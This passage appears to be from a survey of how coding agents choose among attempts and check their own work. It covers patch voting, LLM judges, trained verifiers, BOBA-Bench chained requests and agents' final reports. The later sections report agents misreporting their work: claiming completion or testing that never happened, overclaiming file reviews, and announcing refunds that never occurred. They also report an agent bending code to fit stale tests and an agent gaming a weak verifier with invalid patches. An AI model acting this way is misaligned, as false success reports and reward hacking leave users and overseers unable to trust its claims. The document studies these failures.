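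A system can also choose a patch by voting among the candidates without running them. In *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) compared two such voting rules on SWE-bench Verified. They made four attempts per task with two sizes of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and applied both rules to the same patches.

The simpler rule compares the lines that two patches add or delete. It divides the number of changes they share by the number of distinct changes across both. If one patch changes lines 1, 2 and 3, and another makes the same changes to lines 2 and 3 but also changes line 4, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The system submits the patch with the highest average overlap with the others. This rule often doesn't produce a single winner, because two or more patches tied for first place on 16.5% to 47.4% of tasks, depending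 on the setting.

The other rule uses the model's internal activity. The gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The smaller model has 32 experts per layer and uses four for each token. To compare patches, the model reads the task and one finished patch, and the system records what share of the routing weight each expert received. The similarity of two such records, u and v, is:

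similarity = Σ min(u_i, v_i) / Σ max(u_i, v_i)

With only three experts, the records (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) have a similarity of 0.9 / 1.1, or 0.82. Much of a patch is predictable syntax, so the rule uses only the quarter of its tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The system again picks the patch with the highest average similarity to the others.

| | gpt-oss, average of six settings | Qwen3.6-35B |
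|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 44.9% | 41.7% |
| Text overlap | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Routing agreement | 48.2% | 45.2% |
| Text overlap, with routing to break ties | 48.3% | 45.6% |
| Oracle selection | 60.9% | 50.6% |

Choosing a patch by routing or by text overlap in the changed lines beats picking at random, but routing adds almost nothing over text overlap. On the Qwen model's 498 tasks, only routing found a correct patch in ten cases, and only text overlap did in nine. Text overlap also takes less computation and works with closed models, whose routing an operator can't see.

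The routing record of a single patch doesn't show whether the patch is right, because successful and failed patches have very similar records. Comparing it with other attempts helps only a little. When a task had both successful and failed attempts, agreement ranked a successful one above a failed one 66% of the time. Neither rule is likely to pick a correct patch that resembles none of the others, so Chen, Nian and colleagues suggest adding evidence from running the code to find such patches.

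### Judging the whole run

An agent's attempt leaves a patch and a record of the commands it ran, their output and the errors it ignored. The method by Kwok and colleagues, which averages a model's possible ratings instead of taking the most likely one, has the model read two complete records at a time. The model rates them separately on three criteria: whether the agent met all the requirements, whether the final output is what was asked for, and whether the logs still contain signs of failure. On pairs of graded Terminal-Bench attempts, the model ranked 75% to 76% of the pairs correctly using any single criterion, and 78.3% using all three.

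Comparing every pair becomes expensive as the number of attempts grows. The method therefore arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares only neighbours at first. It takes the attempts with the best results, called pivots, and compares every other attempt with each of them. For N attempts and k pivots, the number of comparisons is:

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

With 20 attempts and two pivots, the tournament takes 57 comparisons instead of comparing all 190 pairs. With five attempts there are only ten pairs, so it saves few or no comparisons.

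Kwok and colleagues made five attempts with GPT-5.5 at each task of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, as the judge. The score rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, while oracle selection would have reached 92.1%. Since the benchmark has 89 tasks, this is a gain of about three tasks out of a possible eight. The researchers had also used graded attempts from Terminal-Bench to measure the effect of the method's settings, so hidden tests may have influenced the design.

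On SWE-bench Verified, a judge chose among three patches for each task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The judge's picks solved 78.2% of the tasks, compared with 76.1% for random picks and 84.4% for an oracle that picks a correct patch whenever there is one. Claude Opus 4.5 alone solved 76.8%, so an operator who already knew it was the best model would have gained only 1.4 points, or seven tasks, by running the other two models and a judge.

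NVIDIA applied the same method in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), using one model to both make and judge the attempts. With five attempts per task, Nemotron 3.5 Super rose from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 24.6% to 34.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. With three attempts, it gained 2.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, 1.9 on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and only 1.1 on SWE-bench Verified.

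NVIDIA had the model read each pair of attempts in both orders, because a model may favor whichever attempt comes first. With three criteria, this took six readings per pair, or roughly 50 to 70 per task with five attempts. Each reading covered two complete records. Kwok and colleagues repeated each criterion eight times, for 24 readings per pair. These readings add to the computation needed to make the attempts.

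General criteria like these may miss what a particular repository requires. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes a judge that instead scores patches against a checklist based on the repository's context. Such a checklist could include conventions that are clear from the surrounding code but missing from the bug report.

### Verifiers trained on graded work

The judges above received no special training for choosing patches. Trained verifiers learn from graded attempts at other tasks, so they rely on grading done in advance.

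Sun and colleagues compared three such verifiers on SWE-bench Verified. Their agent, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, solved 55.0% of the tasks with one attempt. Two of the verifiers, one from the R2E-Gym project and one from the open-source agent system OpenHands, read the record of an attempt and estimate the probability that it succeeded. When the verifier chose among eight attempts, the agent solved 59.4% of the tasks with the R2E-Gym verifier and 59.6% with the OpenHands verifier. Results with the R2E-Gym verifier stopped improving at about five attempts, and those with the OpenHands verifier became erratic after three.

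The third verifier, the researchers' own, reached 68.2%. It simulates a test runner by writing a report on which tests would pass, then gives a verdict. The system runs it three times on each attempt and picks the attempt with the highest average score.

However, this verifier's instructions contain the true fix and the hidden tests for the task, which an agent working on a new bug would not have. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform without a grader. The verifier's lead of nearly nine points over the others may come from this information rather than from the simulated report. The attempts may have benefited too, because the second model that simulated the results of the agent's commands also had access to the true fix.

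Even with the answers, the 32-billion-parameter version of the verifier judged only 75.4% of patches correctly, and 22% of the patches it approved failed the real tests. Predicting what a large codebase will do is difficult even when the correct change is known.

Training an agent against a weak verifier can also do harm. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues used a verifier that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Including that reasoning had raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2% in a smaller comparison. After about 20 training steps, the agent began to submit short, invalid patches that the weaker verifier accepted. Choosing among very large numbers of attempts could cause a milder form of the same problem, as it can with MaxPass.

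### Longer runs and reused steps

An operator can also use more computation on each attempt instead of adding attempts. *SWE-Master* (2026) calls this sequential scaling, as opposed to parallel scaling, in which the system makes several attempts and chooses one. Sequential scaling produces only one patch, so the system doesn't have to choose. In the paper's experiment, the model's context stayed at 128,000 tokens, and the agent solved 61.4% of its tasks when the limit on interactions with the environment was raised from 25 to 150.

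More steps help only if the agent is still making progress. Chen, Nian and colleagues measured how closely each action's routing resembled that of the agent's recent actions. Among 1,021 attempts, the least repetitive fifth succeeded 33.8% of the time and the most repetitive fifth 5.4%. Difficult tasks may cause both repetition and failure, so this doesn't prove that repetition causes failure, but it suggests that many long runs are stuck.

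They used the finding to guide the agent. At each step the model proposes 16 actions, and while the agent is exploring, the system picks the one least like its recent actions. On 200 tasks with the smaller gpt-oss model, the system solved 50.5% when it chose among guided attempts by routing agreement, compared with 45.4% when it picked at random from unguided attempts. Most of the computation for guided attempts goes into proposed actions that the agent never carries out.

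*SWE-Replay* (2026) reduces the cost of extra attempts by replaying steps from earlier ones instead of always starting from scratch. On SWE-bench Verified, it cost up to 17.4% less than making independent attempts and solved more tasks. On SWE-bench Pro and the multilingual benchmark, the saving was at most 9.0%. Even with a 17.4% saving, five attempts would cost more than four times as much as one.

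Reusing steps also makes the attempts less independent. If the agent has chosen the wrong file, every attempt that continues from that point may repeat the mistake. In experiments by Chen, Nian and colleagues, agreement among actions proposed from the same starting point did little to distinguish successes from failures, while agreement among separate attempts did somewhat better. There is therefore less reason to trust a vote among attempts that share steps.

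*SWE-TRACE* saves money earlier in the run. A judge scores the actions the agent proposes, and the system drops the weak ones before running them in the environment. This avoids completing attempts that are likely to fail, but an early mistake by the judge can discard the only route to a correct fix.

### A harness for contest problems

Poetiq, which builds harnesses for other developers' models, reported results in May 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, the set of difficult contest problems. Its harness raised GPT-5.5's score from 89.6% to 93.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 78.6% to 90.9%. The gap between the models shrank from 11 points to three, and Gemini with the harness scored higher than GPT-5.5 without it.

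These gains cover everything the harness does, so they don't show how much comes from choosing among candidates. Poetiq may also have compared versions of the harness on this benchmark. If it did, the gain on new problems could be smaller, as it was in the AgentSWE experiments. Zheng and colleagues continually add new problems to LiveCodeBench Pro, so problems that appeared after Poetiq finished the harness would be a fair test.

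### The systems side by side

Scores are percentages. The cost column leaves out the cost of making the candidates, except for TEX. The TEX row covers tests that reproduce a bug, and its random pick is made after the agents have shared their results. For Poetiq, the random-pick column gives the model's score without the harness.

| Method | Benchmark and model | Candidates | Random pick | Chosen | Oracle | Recovered share | Cost of choosing | Right answers used |
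|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional Majority Voting | LiveCodeBench, Qwen3 4B Instruct | 64 | 30.8 | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57% | Running every program | The benchmark's test inputs |
| TEX | SWT-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 89.2 | 42% | Whole method costs 12 times a single agent | None in choosing |
| Text overlap | SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss | 4 | 44.9 | 48.0 | 60.9 | 19% | Almost none | None in choosing |
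| Routing agreement | SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss | 4 | 44.9 | 48.2 | 60.9 | 21% | One reading per patch | None in choosing |
| Routing agreement | SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6 | 4 | 41.7 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 39% | One reading per patch | None in choosing |
| Judging whole runs | SWE-bench Verified, three models | 3 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 25% | 24 readings per pair | Graded attempts, to study settings |
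| Judging whole runs | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 | 5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 38% | 24 readings per pair | Graded attempts, to study settings |
| Judging its own runs | Terminal-Bench 2.1, Nemotron 3.5 Super | 5 | 62.7 | 71.9 | | | Six readings per pair | None in choosing |
| Judging its own runs | DeepSWE, Nemotron 3.5 Super | 5 | 24.6 | 34.5 | | | Six readings per pair | None in choosing |
| R2E-Gym verifier | SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 32B | 8 | 55.0 | 59.4 | | | Reading each attempt | Graded attempts, in training |
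| OpenHands verifier | SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 32B | 8 | 55.0 | 59.6 | | | Reading each attempt | Graded attempts, in training |
| SWE-World verifier | SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 32B | 8 | 55.0 | 68.2 | | | Three readings per attempt | True fix and hidden tests, while choosing |
| Poetiq's harness | LiveCodeBench Pro, GPT-5.5 | | 89.6 | 93.9 | | | | Unclear |
| Poetiq's harness | LiveCodeBench Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 78.6 | 90.9 | | | | Unclear |

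The highest recovered share was on short programs, which a computer can run on many shared inputs. The largest gain on SWE-bench Verified came from the only verifier that saw the answers. The rows differ in model, benchmark and number of candidates, so only comparisons on the same candidate pool can rank the methods. Those comparisons are text overlap against routing agreement, and the three trained verifiers against one another.

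### Why the gain changes as models improve

The possible gain is largest when a model solves a task some of the time. If each of k independent attempts at a task succeeds with probability q, the most that choosing can add is pass@k minus the success rate of a random pick:

possible gain = 1 − (1 − q)^k − q

For five attempts, this gives:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Oracle selection | Possible gain | Mixed cases with only one correct attempt |
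|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 31 points | 80% |
| 30% | 83% | 53 points | 43% |
| 50% | 97% | 47 points | 17% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 20 points | 1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 10 points | 0.1% |

The possible gain grows until q reaches about a third and then shrinks. The last column covers cases in which some attempts succeed and others fail. A rule based on agreement has little chance of finding a correct attempt at low success rates, because it is usually the only one, whereas at higher rates several correct attempts can match. A better model therefore makes it easier to choose a correct attempt, but leaves less to gain from choosing.

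Benchmark tasks differ in difficulty, and choosing among a model's attempts helps only on tasks that the model solves some of the time. For a model with a pass@1 of 80%, choosing could add 20 points if the model solves every task 80% of the time, but nothing if it always solves the same 80% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench was between these extremes. It failed 16.9% of its attempts, but all five attempts failed on seven of the 89 tasks, so choosing could add only nine points.

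Results that Sun and colleagues collected from other systems fit this pattern. An agent that solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt gained 15.0 points with 16 attempts, and one that solved 52.6% gained 6.2. The two agents were built differently, though, so their starting scores may not explain the difference in gains.

The average score alone can't predict the gain from selecting among attempts. When Chen, Nian and colleagues raised the smaller gpt-oss model's reasoning effort from medium to high, a random pick solved about the same share of tasks (45.7% and 45.3%), and the oracle selection score changed little. But the gain from routing agreement rose from 2.5 to 5.7 points. The attempts had become easier to tell apart, although with about 500 tasks, some of the increase could be due to chance.

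The gain also depends on the benchmark. Nemotron 3.5 Super gained 9.2 points on Terminal-Bench but only 2.4 on SWE-bench Pro, even though it solves about half of SWE-bench Pro in one attempt, which should leave plenty of room to improve. Part of the reason is that it made three attempts instead of five. The records may also be more informative on Terminal-Bench, where the commands often show whether a file exists or a program runs. On SWE-bench Pro, success can depend on requirements that appear in neither the description nor the record. On that benchmark's broken tasks, a judge that correctly recognizes good work may still pick a patch that the hidden tests reject.

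## How well agents check their work when left alone

In most coding benchmarks, the work ends when the agent submits a patch. Developers who rely on an agent usually ask for a series of changes to the same code, so later changes build on any mistake that nobody notices. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured the effect of such mistakes with BOBA-Bench, which gives an agent 20 requests in a row and never tells it whether it got any of them right.

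### Twenty requests on the same code

BOBA-Bench has 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the change histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request covers a stretch of history in which the developers changed both the code and its tests. A language model wrote each request's description from the new tests, which the agent never sees.

The agent receives each request in a new conversation, with no memory of earlier requests, and starts from the code it left after the previous one. It can run code and write tests, and it submits when it judges the work finished. The researchers then run the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent gets the next request even if some tests fail. A chain counts as complete if the code passes all the hidden tests after the final request, except those that the developers' own later changes made obsolete.

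Ten agents attempted every chain eight times. They completed 51% of chains on average, ranging from 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Running four of the models in three other harnesses on a sample of 58 chains didn't raise any of their scores.

### How the success rates fit together

The same models solve about 95% of requests when they start from the developers' correct code. These are the averages for the ten agents:

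| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Single requests solved on the developers' code | about 95% |
| Requests in a chain that leave every hidden test passing | 74% |
| Chains without a failure at any request | 39% |
| Chains that end correct | 51% |

Small error rates add up over 20 requests. An agent that gets each request right 95% of the time would get all 20 right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), close to the measured 39%. The failure rate per request stayed roughly constant along the chain, at 3% to 6% depending on the agent. Some chains contain a mistake but still end correct because the agent repairs it while working on a later request.

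The share of requests that leave every hidden test passing ranges from 66% to 84% across agents. It is so far below 95% because an unrepaired mistake makes every later request count as incomplete too. If an agent makes a mistake in request 6 and never fixes it, only five of its 20 requests count as complete, even if it does the 14 after it correctly. Across all ten agents, 9% of requests added a new failure, and another 18% only left an old one in place. Only 27% of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in a chain passed again later, usually within one or two requests.

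Retrying helps with some chains, and the average pass@8 was 71%. Switching to another agent helps less than one might expect. When two agents both failed on a chain, they first failed on the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% expected if the positions were unrelated.

Some of these shared failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. A judge model re-examined 1,733 doubtful cases among 4,787 failed requests. It attributed 795 of them, about one in six of all failures, to hidden tests that were stricter than the description or conflicted with it. Another attempt or another model had passed nearly all of the doubtful requests, so most of these tests could be passed. But no person has yet reviewed the descriptions, which models both wrote and audited. The benchmark also covers only Python, and many of its projects are small, so the exact percentages may not hold for large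 codebases.

### Agent-written code and unchecked code

An agent might fail later requests because its earlier code is hard to build on or because that code contains mistakes. To separate these causes, Cuadron and Gupta gave a model the same request on two versions of a project. The project's developers had written one version. The model had written the other, retrying each earlier request until its code passed the hidden tests, so both versions were correct up to that point.

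The models did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers' code. Across 11 models, scores on their own code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher, and averaged about one point lower. The comparison covers only the stages of a project that a model could reach after passing every earlier request, so it may leave out the hardest parts.

Unchecked mistakes had a much larger effect. In another experiment, the researchers waited until a model submitted a faulty request as finished, then gave it the next one as if nothing had happened. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, not failures it inherited:

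| Share of next requests that failed | Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a correct request | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| After a silent miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| The requests that followed a miss, on the developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |

The last row matters because mistakes tend to occur in difficult parts of a project, where the next request is likely to be difficult too. Harder requests caused about half of the increase for Fable 5 and over a third for GPT-6 Astra. The faulty code caused the rest, between 9 and 19 points, though Fable 5's 9 points could be due to chance.

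Requests failed even more often when several mistakes had accumulated. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, failed 8% of requests when no earlier mistake remained, 16% when one remained and 30% when two did. These figures don't control for difficulty, and agents were already doing poorly in chains with many mistakes.

### What the agents' own tests missed

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a passing run was only a weak sign that the work was correct. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Since 59% of the failures followed a passing run, submissions without one must have failed about 9% of the time. An agent that used a passing run as its signal to stop would have gained less than one percentage point of accuracy.

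The comparison shows that the errors left at the end were mostly ones that the agent's tests couldn't detect. The tests may still have helped the agent find and fix many errors before the final run, but the comparison doesn't include those.

Many of the failures were in code that the agent wasn't trying to change. In 44% of the chains that failed, the first failure was in something that had worked before, usually the agent's own work on an earlier request. For example, request 8 in one project added three decorators, which are markers that attach extra behavior to a function. Request 9 asked for a way to combine them. GPT-5.6 checked the project's history for behavior it should preserve and decided there was none because the decorators were new. It redesigned them and tested only the combined form. Two of the decorators stopped working when used alone, even though request 8 had required them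 to work that way.

BOBA-Bench hides the tests for earlier requests, which makes this kind of mistake more likely than in a well-run project. There, the tests for request 8 would normally stay in the code and fail if the changes for request 9 broke the earlier work. When the researchers left the developers' tests for earlier requests in the project, the share of next requests that GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 solved rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. The tests also revealed names and conventions, so not all of the gain came from catching broken behavior.

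Outdated tests can mislead an agent too. In another project, the work on request 2 had removed a colon from the program's output, but two old tests still required it. While working on request 4, Fable 5 noticed that these tests failed. It put the colon back, which undid part of requests 2 and 3, and reported that all 87 tests passed.

Sometimes the agent's own output had already shown the failure. The researchers examined 300 silent misses by five models in an earlier version of the experiment, which ran the whole chain in one conversation. In at least 43 of them (14.3%), the agent's output had named a test that later failed in the hidden check, and the last mention of that test showed it failing. The true share may be higher because agents often print only a summary of their test results.

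### Whether agents test, and whether telling them to helps

Some models don't run the programs they build. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026), six models built the same task-management service in 90 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its finished program in every trial, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. But all six are older models, and the agents in BOBA-Bench almost always run tests, so getting agents to test the right things is now a bigger problem than getting them to test at all.

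Naming a testing method in the instructions doesn't seem to solve this. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Dan Luu asked GPT-5.6 Sol to implement the Zstd file compression format in Rust. He compared 26 versions of the instructions at two levels of reasoning effort, with 80 runs of each. One version had no extra instructions. Others asked for test-driven development (writing tests before code), fuzzing, mathematical proofs of correctness, or simply no mistakes.

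No version did far better than the rest, and the one without extra instructions did well above average. Test-driven development did poorly, as Luu had predicted. At the higher effort level, fuzzing and property-based testing, which checks a general rule on many generated inputs, did slightly better on average than formal proofs.

The agents usually used the method Luu asked for but didn't get its benefit. When he asked for proofs, they mostly proved things that didn't matter. When he asked for property-based tests, they often generated random inputs that the program rejected immediately. In a test of a feature that handles four streams of data, an agent might use four identical streams, so the test couldn't show whether the program had mixed them up.

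Luu found much the same on IMAP, an email protocol, with 40 runs of each version. His results cover one model and instructions that name a technique without explaining how to use it. A short guide he wrote to steer the agent away from its usual habits did reasonably well, so more specific advice may help. His results agree with the SWE-bench Verified experiment by Chen, Peng and colleagues, in which instructions to write more or fewer tests hardly changed the number of solved tasks.

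*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark that also makes agents build on their own code, but with 69 larger tasks in nine languages and a limit of two to four hours per step. Runs that passed a step tended to compare the program with something the agent hadn't written. In one task, the agent had to implement TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. A successful run by Claude Opus 5.5 found and built an independent set of conformance tests, then fixed the bugs they exposed. A failed run by Gemini 4 Argon tested its work only against one existing program.

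In some failed runs, agents also trusted their own tests over the documentation. In an email task, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments of a command to match a test it had written, although the official specification in its workspace gave the correct order. Unlike the losses from ambiguous descriptions, this error can't be explained by missing information. These are selected cases, though, and Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether telling agents to find an independent check would raise their scores.

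### What agents report when they finish

An error that an agent misses does less harm if the agent admits doubt in its final message, but agents often don't. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, agents reported 52% of the failed steps as complete without naming any problem. In another 26%, they listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. They gave lack of time as a reason in only 3%.

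A clean report was therefore weak evidence of success. When agents reported a step as complete and named no problem, it still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% of all steps. The value of a report depended on the model:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps that failed | 43% | 51% | 86% |
| Steps that failed despite a clean report | 26% | 38% | 82% |

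Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, nine final reports contradicted the record of what the agent had done, and in all nine the agent claimed completion. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the record. In four of the nine false reports, the agent said that its code worked or that it had checked it, but it had never run the final version.

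Agents can also misreport how much work they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, for example to decide whether a payment service was ready for release. The files fit within every model's context, and a file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

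In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't say the review was incomplete. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Avoiding these false claims required no difficult judgment about correctness, since each agent's own record showed which files it had opened.

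Similar reports occur in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to check again that a feature was complete. The agent said all ten tasks were done, but the developer got an error when trying the feature because the database lacked a column it needed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can also succeed at a task and still misdescribe what it observed or changed.

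*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures false success, in which an agent says it has completed an action but the system's records show otherwise. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. In simulated customer service, false success accounted for 45% of failures for an airline and 48% for a shop. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with everyday apps, older models recorded success in 75.8% of the failures for which they gave an explicit status.

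False success made up 3% of failures in telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the result on their own device. An independent check may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. But this was the only setting with such a check, it had 15 false successes, and its tasks also differed from those in other settings in other ways.

### Having another agent review the work

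If an agent can't find its own mistakes, an operator could ask another agent to review the work. Cuadron and Gupta took 109 faulty implementations from each of the ten agents and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same agent. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, one at a time and without knowing which agent had written them. A reviewer could make up to 60 model calls and write and run its own tests.

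The reviewers were right 53% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty implementations. Three OpenAI models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. These are the results for four of the ten:

| Reviewer | Faulty work accepted | Correct work rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 19% |
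| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 9% |

GPT-6 Astra stopped the most faulty work, but it rejected correct work almost as often. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at distinguishing faulty work from correct work, but most of its warnings in ordinary use could still be false. If Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 1,000 requests and 86 were faulty, the average rate in the chains, it would reject about 20 of the faulty ones and 71 of the 914 correct ones at the rates above.

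The strict reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own faulty implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations than of other models'. This is probably because a model interprets a description the same way when it reviews an implementation as when it writes one.

This was a hard test for a reviewer. Every faulty implementation had already passed its author's checks, so the sample left out the obvious errors that a review might catch. Some implementations were faulty only because they broke an earlier request, which may be hard to notice from the new request. Even so, the results are close to those of fresh reviewers giving confidence scores on SWE-bench Pro, who also did little better than guessing.

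Reviewing a complete record of the work may not help much either. Advani had five models read customer-service conversations and decide whether the agent had completed the task. None reached an AUROC of 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, even when given the exact requirements. The models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success.

A simple statistical classifier based on the words in the closing message reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. If a person reviewed the 10% of conversations rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier's ratings and 13% using the best model's. But the classifier learned from labeled conversations, and its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop conversations, or vice versa. The models in this comparison were older than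 those in the BOBA-Bench reviews.

### One message from outside

To find out how much of the loss came from not noticing mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta told the agents when they had failed. If an agent's code failed the hidden tests after a request, the agent received a message saying that verification had failed, with no hint about the cause, and got one chance to repair the code before the next request. An agent working alone couldn't have received this message, but a person who tried the program could supply something similar.

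Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained the most, going from 46.4% to 68.6%, while GPT-5.6 gained only one point. Seven of the ten agents improved by clearly more than chance. However, the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke also rose, by 3 to 9 points, probably because the agent began each repair in a fresh conversation and had to work out again what the code was supposed to do.

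How often the agents fixed a mistake depended on the setting:

| Setting | Repaired after the bare message | Repaired when told which tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation as the mistake, five models | 29–45% of failed requests | 46–47% (two models) |
| Fresh conversation after every failure, ten models | 28–60% of newly failing tests | |
| Fresh conversation, separate trials, two models | 13–17% of failed requests | 37–45% |

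In the middle row, agents that received no message repaired only 8% to 30% of the failing tests. The separate trials included failures that earlier repair attempts had not fixed, which may be why the agents fixed fewer.

Naming the failing tests helped more than repeating the bare message. In the same-conversation setting, it raised GPT-5.6's repair rate from 30% to 46%. Repeating the bare message took three rounds to reach about the same level and reached only 54% after eight. So even an agent that knew it had made a mistake often couldn't find it.

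Repairing a mistake seems to help agents with later requests. In the same-conversation setting, 3% to 12% of the next requests failed after a repair, compared with 23% to 31% when the mistake remained. The repairs may not explain the whole difference, because the mistakes that agents fixed may have been in easier parts of the projects. Starting a fresh conversation on the faulty code without the message didn't help.

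The message was useful even when it was sometimes wrong. On 100 chains in the same-conversation setting, GPT-5.6 completed 44 without messages and 60 when they were always accurate. When the researchers also rejected one in ten correct submissions, it completed 58. When they rejected half of them, it completed 47, losing most of the gain. A strict reviewer such as GPT-6 Astra would wrongly reject about half of correct submissions, and it would also miss many of the failures that the hidden tests caught.

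## How far the results carry over to other tasks

Programming work is easier for an agent to check because the agent can run the code, compare two outputs exactly, and tell from a good task description what counts as correct. Other tasks rarely have all three features. A search question may have one short answer, but the agent can't run that answer to test it. A data conversion can run without errors and still misrepresent the data, and a summary has no single correct version.

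Agents still do better on many of these tasks when they choose among several finished attempts, though the gain is often smaller than on code. Deciding whether a single result is right is harder, especially when the task is open to interpretation.

### Merging answers or choosing one

The clearest comparison uses the same small models on every task. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question several times. A model then read all the answers and either wrote a new one stating the majority view or picked an existing one. They tried both methods with a judge model trained to evaluate answers and with the general Llama model.

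| | DROP (questions on a text) | HotpotQA (questions on several texts) | GTA (tool use) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 59.0% | 74.5% | 65.8% | 60.8% | 44.5% |
| Merged by the judge model | 58.0% | 70.5% | 39.7% | 65.2% | 49.9% |
| Merged by the general model | 55.0% | 68.0% | 50.4% | 65.9% | 52.0% |
| Picked by the judge model | 62.0% | 75.5% | 71.4% | 76.2% | 58.1% |
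| Picked by the general model | 63.0% | 76.0% | 67.7% | 69.5% | 57.4% |

Merging improved results on code but worsened them on every other task, most of all tool use. Ro and colleagues attribute this to the judge model's training, which they think made it worse at following format rules. A tool call needs exact names and values in a fixed layout, so a rewritten call can fail even if its content is right.

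This can explain only part of the loss. The general model also lowered the tool-use score by 15 points, and it did worse than the judge model on both sets of questions. Code needs a strict format too, yet merging raised both code scores. A simpler explanation is that a model writing a new answer can add a mistake that none of the original answers contained.

Picking an existing answer avoids this risk, and it scored higher than using no check on all five tasks with both models. With the judge model, the gains were 14 to 15 points on code and 1 to 6 points on the other tasks. The larger gains on code can't come from running the programs, because the judge only read them. The comparison leaves out pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k attempts, so code may have had more correct answers to find.

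The best check also varied between tasks of the same type, such as two sets of mathematics problems. *Sherlock* therefore trains a small model to choose a check for each step of a job, weighing the check's likely gain against the resources it uses. To train this model for a new field, an operator needs example runs with known right answers. An agent in an unfamiliar field has no such examples, so it may be unclear which of its checks help and which do harm.

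### Search, reasoning and tool use

Larger models show a similar difference between tasks. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) introduces General AgentBench, built from 496 tasks in seven existing benchmarks that cover web search, coding, mathematical reasoning over long documents, and tool use. An agent has access to 301 tools at once and has to work out which ones suit the task.

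Five models from 2025 made up to four attempts at each task. To choose one, the model compared two attempts at a time and kept the winner for the next comparison. For search and reasoning, Li and colleagues also had the model group answers with the same meaning and take the largest group. The averages over the five models were:

| | Search | Coding | Reasoning | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 19.1% | 16.8% | 38.0% | 52.3% |
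| At least one of four correct (pass@4) | 29.7% | 30.0% | 58.7% | 66.4% |
| Chosen by comparing pairs | 24.2% | 25.2% | 42.7% | 52.2% |
| Chosen by voting | 25.1% | | 50.1% | |
| Share recovered by comparing pairs | 49% | 64% | 23% | 0% |

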